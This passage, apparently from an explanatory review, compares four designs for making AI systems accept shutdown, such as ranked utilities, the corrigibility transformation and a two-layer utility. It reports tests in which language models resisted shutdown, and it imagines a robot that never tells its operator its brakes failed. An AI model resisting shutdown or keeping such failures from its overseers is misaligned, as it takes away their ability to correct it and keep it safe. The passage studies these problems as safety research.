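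Uncertainty brings back the earlier worry that a machine would spend all its time testing its own switch. A machine with a 99.9999% chance of obeying successfully would put any action that raised this chance ahead of all its tasks. The paper recognises this difficulty for rules such as "do not kill", since driving to fetch coffee always carries some risk of a fatal accident. It argues that shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot take over from an autopilot. That helps with interpreting the command but doesn't stop the machine from pursuing ever smaller improvements in reliability.

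### When people cannot compare two options

The lower layer is still a value learner, and the paper makes a separate proposal about what it should learn. People often care about several things that conflict. Suppose an owner scores one arrangement of her study 9 for tidiness and 3 for convenience, and another 5 for tidiness and 8 for convenience. She prefers the first only if tidiness gets more than about 56% of the weight. If that weight varies between 50% and 60% from day to day, her preference will change too.

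A person who can't compare two options may change her answer without making a mistake, but a robot that assumes she has a single fixed preference will treat the changes as errors. Earlier results on the off-switch game show that deferring is never the best choice for a robot that is certain of her utilities and thinks she makes errors. The paper recommends letting people say that they can't compare two options. The robot then learns several utility functions, and if the human is rational, no other option is better than deferring on all of them. However, people who provide training data for language models usually have to choose one option.

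The paper's simulations test only deference, and it leaves implementing the two-layer utility to future work. Existing language models don't reliably follow a ranking of this kind. Developers usually intend instructions in the *system prompt*, which sets a model's general behaviour, to take priority over the user's. But the paper notes that in the maths tests by Schlatter and colleagues, most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

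### How the designs compare

| Design | What it assumes | What it establishes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked utilities | Accurate safety utilities and a capped task reward | In one round, the machine always waits for approval; the multi-round proof needs γ below 0.1 | Acting without approval |
| Corrigibility transformation | The machine predicts that refusal works; blocking updates carries a penalty | Accepting updates is best for any basic goal, with no loss before the first request | A machine that cannot refuse |
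| Same-length preferences | Training produces neutrality that lasts in new settings | A plausible argument against costly resistance, with partial support from tests | The benefits of choosing a longer run |
| Two-layer utility | A clear instruction that the machine cannot influence | No task can outweigh the instruction | Any trade-off between obedience and the task |

The two-layer design is the only one that requires a value learner. Its machine keeps a distribution over the human's utilities and defers when it is unsure about a task, but it obeys shutdown commands because of the layer that designers wrote. A value learner or a programmer could supply Nayebi's task utility and the corrigibility transformation's input goal. Same-length preferences also work with any goal that can rank runs of equal length.

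All four designs therefore separate obedience from learned values. A value learner in one of them could still treat a press as evidence about what its owner wants, but it wouldn't have to interpret the press correctly before stopping, so the designs can tolerate Carey's sign error at the moment of the command.

Keeping the human informed is harder to separate from learned values. *Corrigibility Transformation* leaves vigilance and caution to the original goal, and Nayebi's net-benefit result assumes them. If the delivery robot's learned reward gave no weight to brake failures, it might accept every shutdown order but never tell its operator that the brakes had failed.
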